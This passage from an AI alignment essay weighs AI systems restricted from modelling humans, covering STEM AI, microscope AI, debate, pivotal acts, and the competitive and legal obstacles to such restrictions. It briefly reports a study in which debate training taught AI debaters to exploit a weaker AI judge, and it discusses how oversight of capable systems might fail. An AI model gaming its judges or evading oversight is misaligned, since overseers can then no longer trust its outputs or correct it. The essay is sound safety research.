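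Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and an engineer can run the program on that input even if the critic knows nothing about engineers. A restricted system could therefore be a good critic where objections are quick to test. People have to rely much more on the argument when the question is how a drug will affect patients after twenty years. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to subjects without automatic checks.

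They also describe earlier work in which developers trained a system to write solutions that a small AI verifier could assess, which made the solutions easier to follow. A restricted system could practise writing clearly this way without human judges. It would learn about the verifier instead of the judges, but a verifier trained on human text would still pass on some information about people.

In Hubinger's "microscope AI" proposal, developers would train a system to make predictions, then use transparency tools to study what it had learned and apply that knowledge themselves. Because they wouldn't ask the system for explanations, it wouldn't need to model a reader. But people would have to do all the work of understanding what it had learned, and they would need better tools than they have now.

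The ability to model humans can also be useful to an AI that judges debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, they judged disputed claims correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. But the AI judges may also have known more of the facts, so imitating people may not explain the difference.

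Debate is still vulnerable to manipulation. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved debaters' mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. In another study from that year, debate training led to less exploitation of the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback did. A restricted system would be less able to exploit its overseers, but it would also give them less of this help with oversight.

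### Garrabrant's three-part claim

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what the system could achieve. Garrabrant thinks it may be possible to build a system that does advanced science without human models, that such a system may be safer, and that its science may be enough to protect the world from dangerous AI. He doesn't think all of this is likely, but he thinks it's likely enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah is somewhat more pessimistic about each part.

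| Claim | Garrabrant | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Science without human models is possible | Plausible | True for some tasks, such as AlphaFold's, but he would probably bet against good scientific reasoning in general |
| It is safer | Moderately likely | Mostly agrees for systems somewhat smarter than people, but not for vastly smarter ones |
| It is enough to matter | Unlikely, but worth investigating | Would bet against it, though with less than 99% confidence |

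Small differences between estimates compound when all three parts have to be true. Suppose one person gives the parts probabilities of 40%, 60% and 20%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. The whole claim then has a probability of 4.8%. Someone who puts each figure ten points lower gets 1.5%.

The larger disagreement was about the alternatives. Shah thought a plan based on amplification was more than a hundred times as likely to work as the plan without human models, which puts the latter's chance below 1%. He preferred to improve the way people already build AI, which he thought could perhaps halve the risk. Garrabrant had no plan he expected to work, so an unlikely one looked better to him.

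The second and third parts may also conflict. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* argues that any science important enough to protect the world would be very new and difficult. To do such science, a system would have to direct its thinking strategically, and it would then be hard to stop it from acting strategically in the outside world. Training it to stop whenever its thoughts approached a dangerous topic would probably either fail or cripple it, because topics overlap so much. If this is right, lacking human models would not be enough to keep a system safe once it could do enough to matter. But the argument is mostly conceptual and doesn't show how capable a system could become before reaching that point.

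### Cures, materials and the next AI system

Hubinger judges STEM AI by whether it would serve the purposes people want advanced AI for, which he calls performance competitiveness. His case doesn't depend on STEM AI protecting the world. Confining a system to science could severely limit its uses, but cures for major illnesses or advances in nanotechnology might be worth more than everything other kinds of advanced AI could offer. He argues that if developers mainly want such benefits, STEM AI might be a perfectly acceptable substitute.

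He also sees a serious drawback in STEM AI, which is the only one of his 11 proposals that can't help align later systems. Aligning an AI with people requires modeling them, which STEM AI must avoid to stay safe. Its discoveries could also make dangerous systems easier to build. A much faster computer chip, for example, would help every developer who could buy one, including those with no interest in safety. The profits could pay for more alignment research, but people would have to do that research without the system's help.

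Hubinger's objection is a little too broad. A system confined to mathematics might still prove theorems about learning algorithms or find faults in the software that developers use to inspect networks. A listener to the later conversation suggested that AI safety might need only reasoning about agents in general. But Garrabrant considers such reasoning risky, so developers might have to weaken the restriction for the system to contribute more to alignment.

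### Pivotal acts

Some researchers set a much higher standard for what a restricted system should achieve. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers mean something that decisively improves humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI. The article excludes curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis because neither would solve the alignment problem. By this standard, Hubinger's cures could justify building a STEM AI as a product but not as a way to make the world safe from AI.

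In one of Arbital's examples, a behaviourist genie, which lacks human models, builds a device that scans human brains and runs them on a computer. The genie does not simulate any whole brain to test the device. Its operators then copy fifty researchers and run the copies, which are very detailed human models, 10,000 times faster than normal. In one day, each copy would have about 27 years to work on alignment, and the group would have nearly 1,400 researcher-years. The copies might still fail, but they would have far more time than anyone else.

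The device would be only part of the plan. Someone would also have to foresee whether a government would seize it, whether rivals would steal the design and whether the public would tolerate it. Shah pointed out in a comment on the 2019 post that a system without human models couldn't consider how society would respond to any of its actions, so people would have to make the plan and use the system for specific inventions. Shah thought this would be particularly difficult, but said he had little more than intuition for that view.

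In the later discussion, a more optimistic listener thought that someone who invented nuclear weapons in, say, 1800 could have found many ways to turn that lead into influence. Shah doubted this would be easy for anyone who wasn't already a major power. Another listener said that gaining control would not by itself make AI safe.

Other researchers object to looking for pivotal acts at all. *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity may need to change course, but argues against relying on one person, institution or AI system to make that happen. An institution willing to attempt a pivotal act could do more harm than good, or provoke reactions that prevent the act. A comment on *pivotal acts means something specific* says that the term encourages people to think of heroic actions, although complex systems mostly don't become safer through heroic changes. If many smaller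 improvements can add up to safety, a restricted system could contribute without doing anything pivotal, for example by finding security flaws in the computers that store AI models.

### Who could keep to the restriction

Paul Christiano was the commenter who doubted that people would give up so much usefulness for a behaviourist genie, according to an archived copy of Arbital's article. He also developed the idea of iterated amplification, so he was comparing the genie with plans that keep people closely involved. He called the loss of usefulness a "massive efficacy hit". He also suspected a deeper fault in any system that is safe only while ignorant of people, and called it a "super scary bug".

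Bensinger's comments on the 2019 post partly answer the worry about a deeper fault. He argued that the first developers of very capable AI will be short of time and experience, and that a method that controls a system with some abilities may fail once the system has more. Developers might therefore have good reason to begin with an easier system, even if they don't trust their methods for a harder one.

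Christiano's objection about usefulness is harder to answer, because a developer that adopted the restriction alone would lose ground to its competitors. Hubinger asks whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a safer training method without losing its lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals and could finish an unrestricted system in a year. If the restriction makes the work take 50% longer, the company and its rivals would finish together after 18 months. The company's system would also be worse at following instructions and explaining its work, so many customers would choose a rival's.

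Shah thought a single developer could keep to the restriction if its abilities jumped far ahead of everyone else's and it used them to carry out a pivotal act. It could then decide not to build more useful systems that model humans, and stop others from building them. He considered this scenario particularly unlikely. The scenario is also hard to reconcile with a market in which several companies offer comparable systems.

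Garrabrant suggested that AI might have developed more like a STEM AI if safety researchers had not promoted learning from people. Shah replied that developers would have turned to human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a reward, and Garrabrant accepted this. Developers are therefore drawn to human models because they are useful, and would be even if every safety researcher argued against them.

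A treaty could remove some of that pressure by restricting every developer at once. Inspectors could prove a serious violation more easily than they could prove compliance, and they would also have to find systems that developers kept secret. Shah accepted that strong global coordination could make the restriction possible, but guessed that others were pessimistic about achieving that coordination.

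A national law would be easier to pass than a treaty but would cover fewer developers. Skladany's version would leave most of a language model's knowledge of people intact. A stricter law, such as a ban on training with ordinary human text, would outlaw the general-purpose systems that companies already sell. Lawmakers might find it easier to restrict particular uses, such as systems that choose political messages for individual voters.

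Shah thinks it is worth steering AI towards tasks that require little human modelling, such as physics and engineering, and away from ones that require a lot, such as sales and marketing. This is less ambitious than a ban, and it would not require testing whether a system lacks human models. Governments could pay for AI that designs batteries, for example, and companies could decline to build products whose main purpose is to persuade. Shah regards steering of this kind as largely separate from technical safety research.

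The benefit would depend on which systems people used. An engineer who asks a general chatbot about steel is still using a system that learned about people from text. A specialised system like AlphaFold has almost no information about people, and a company that needs protein structures loses nothing by choosing it.
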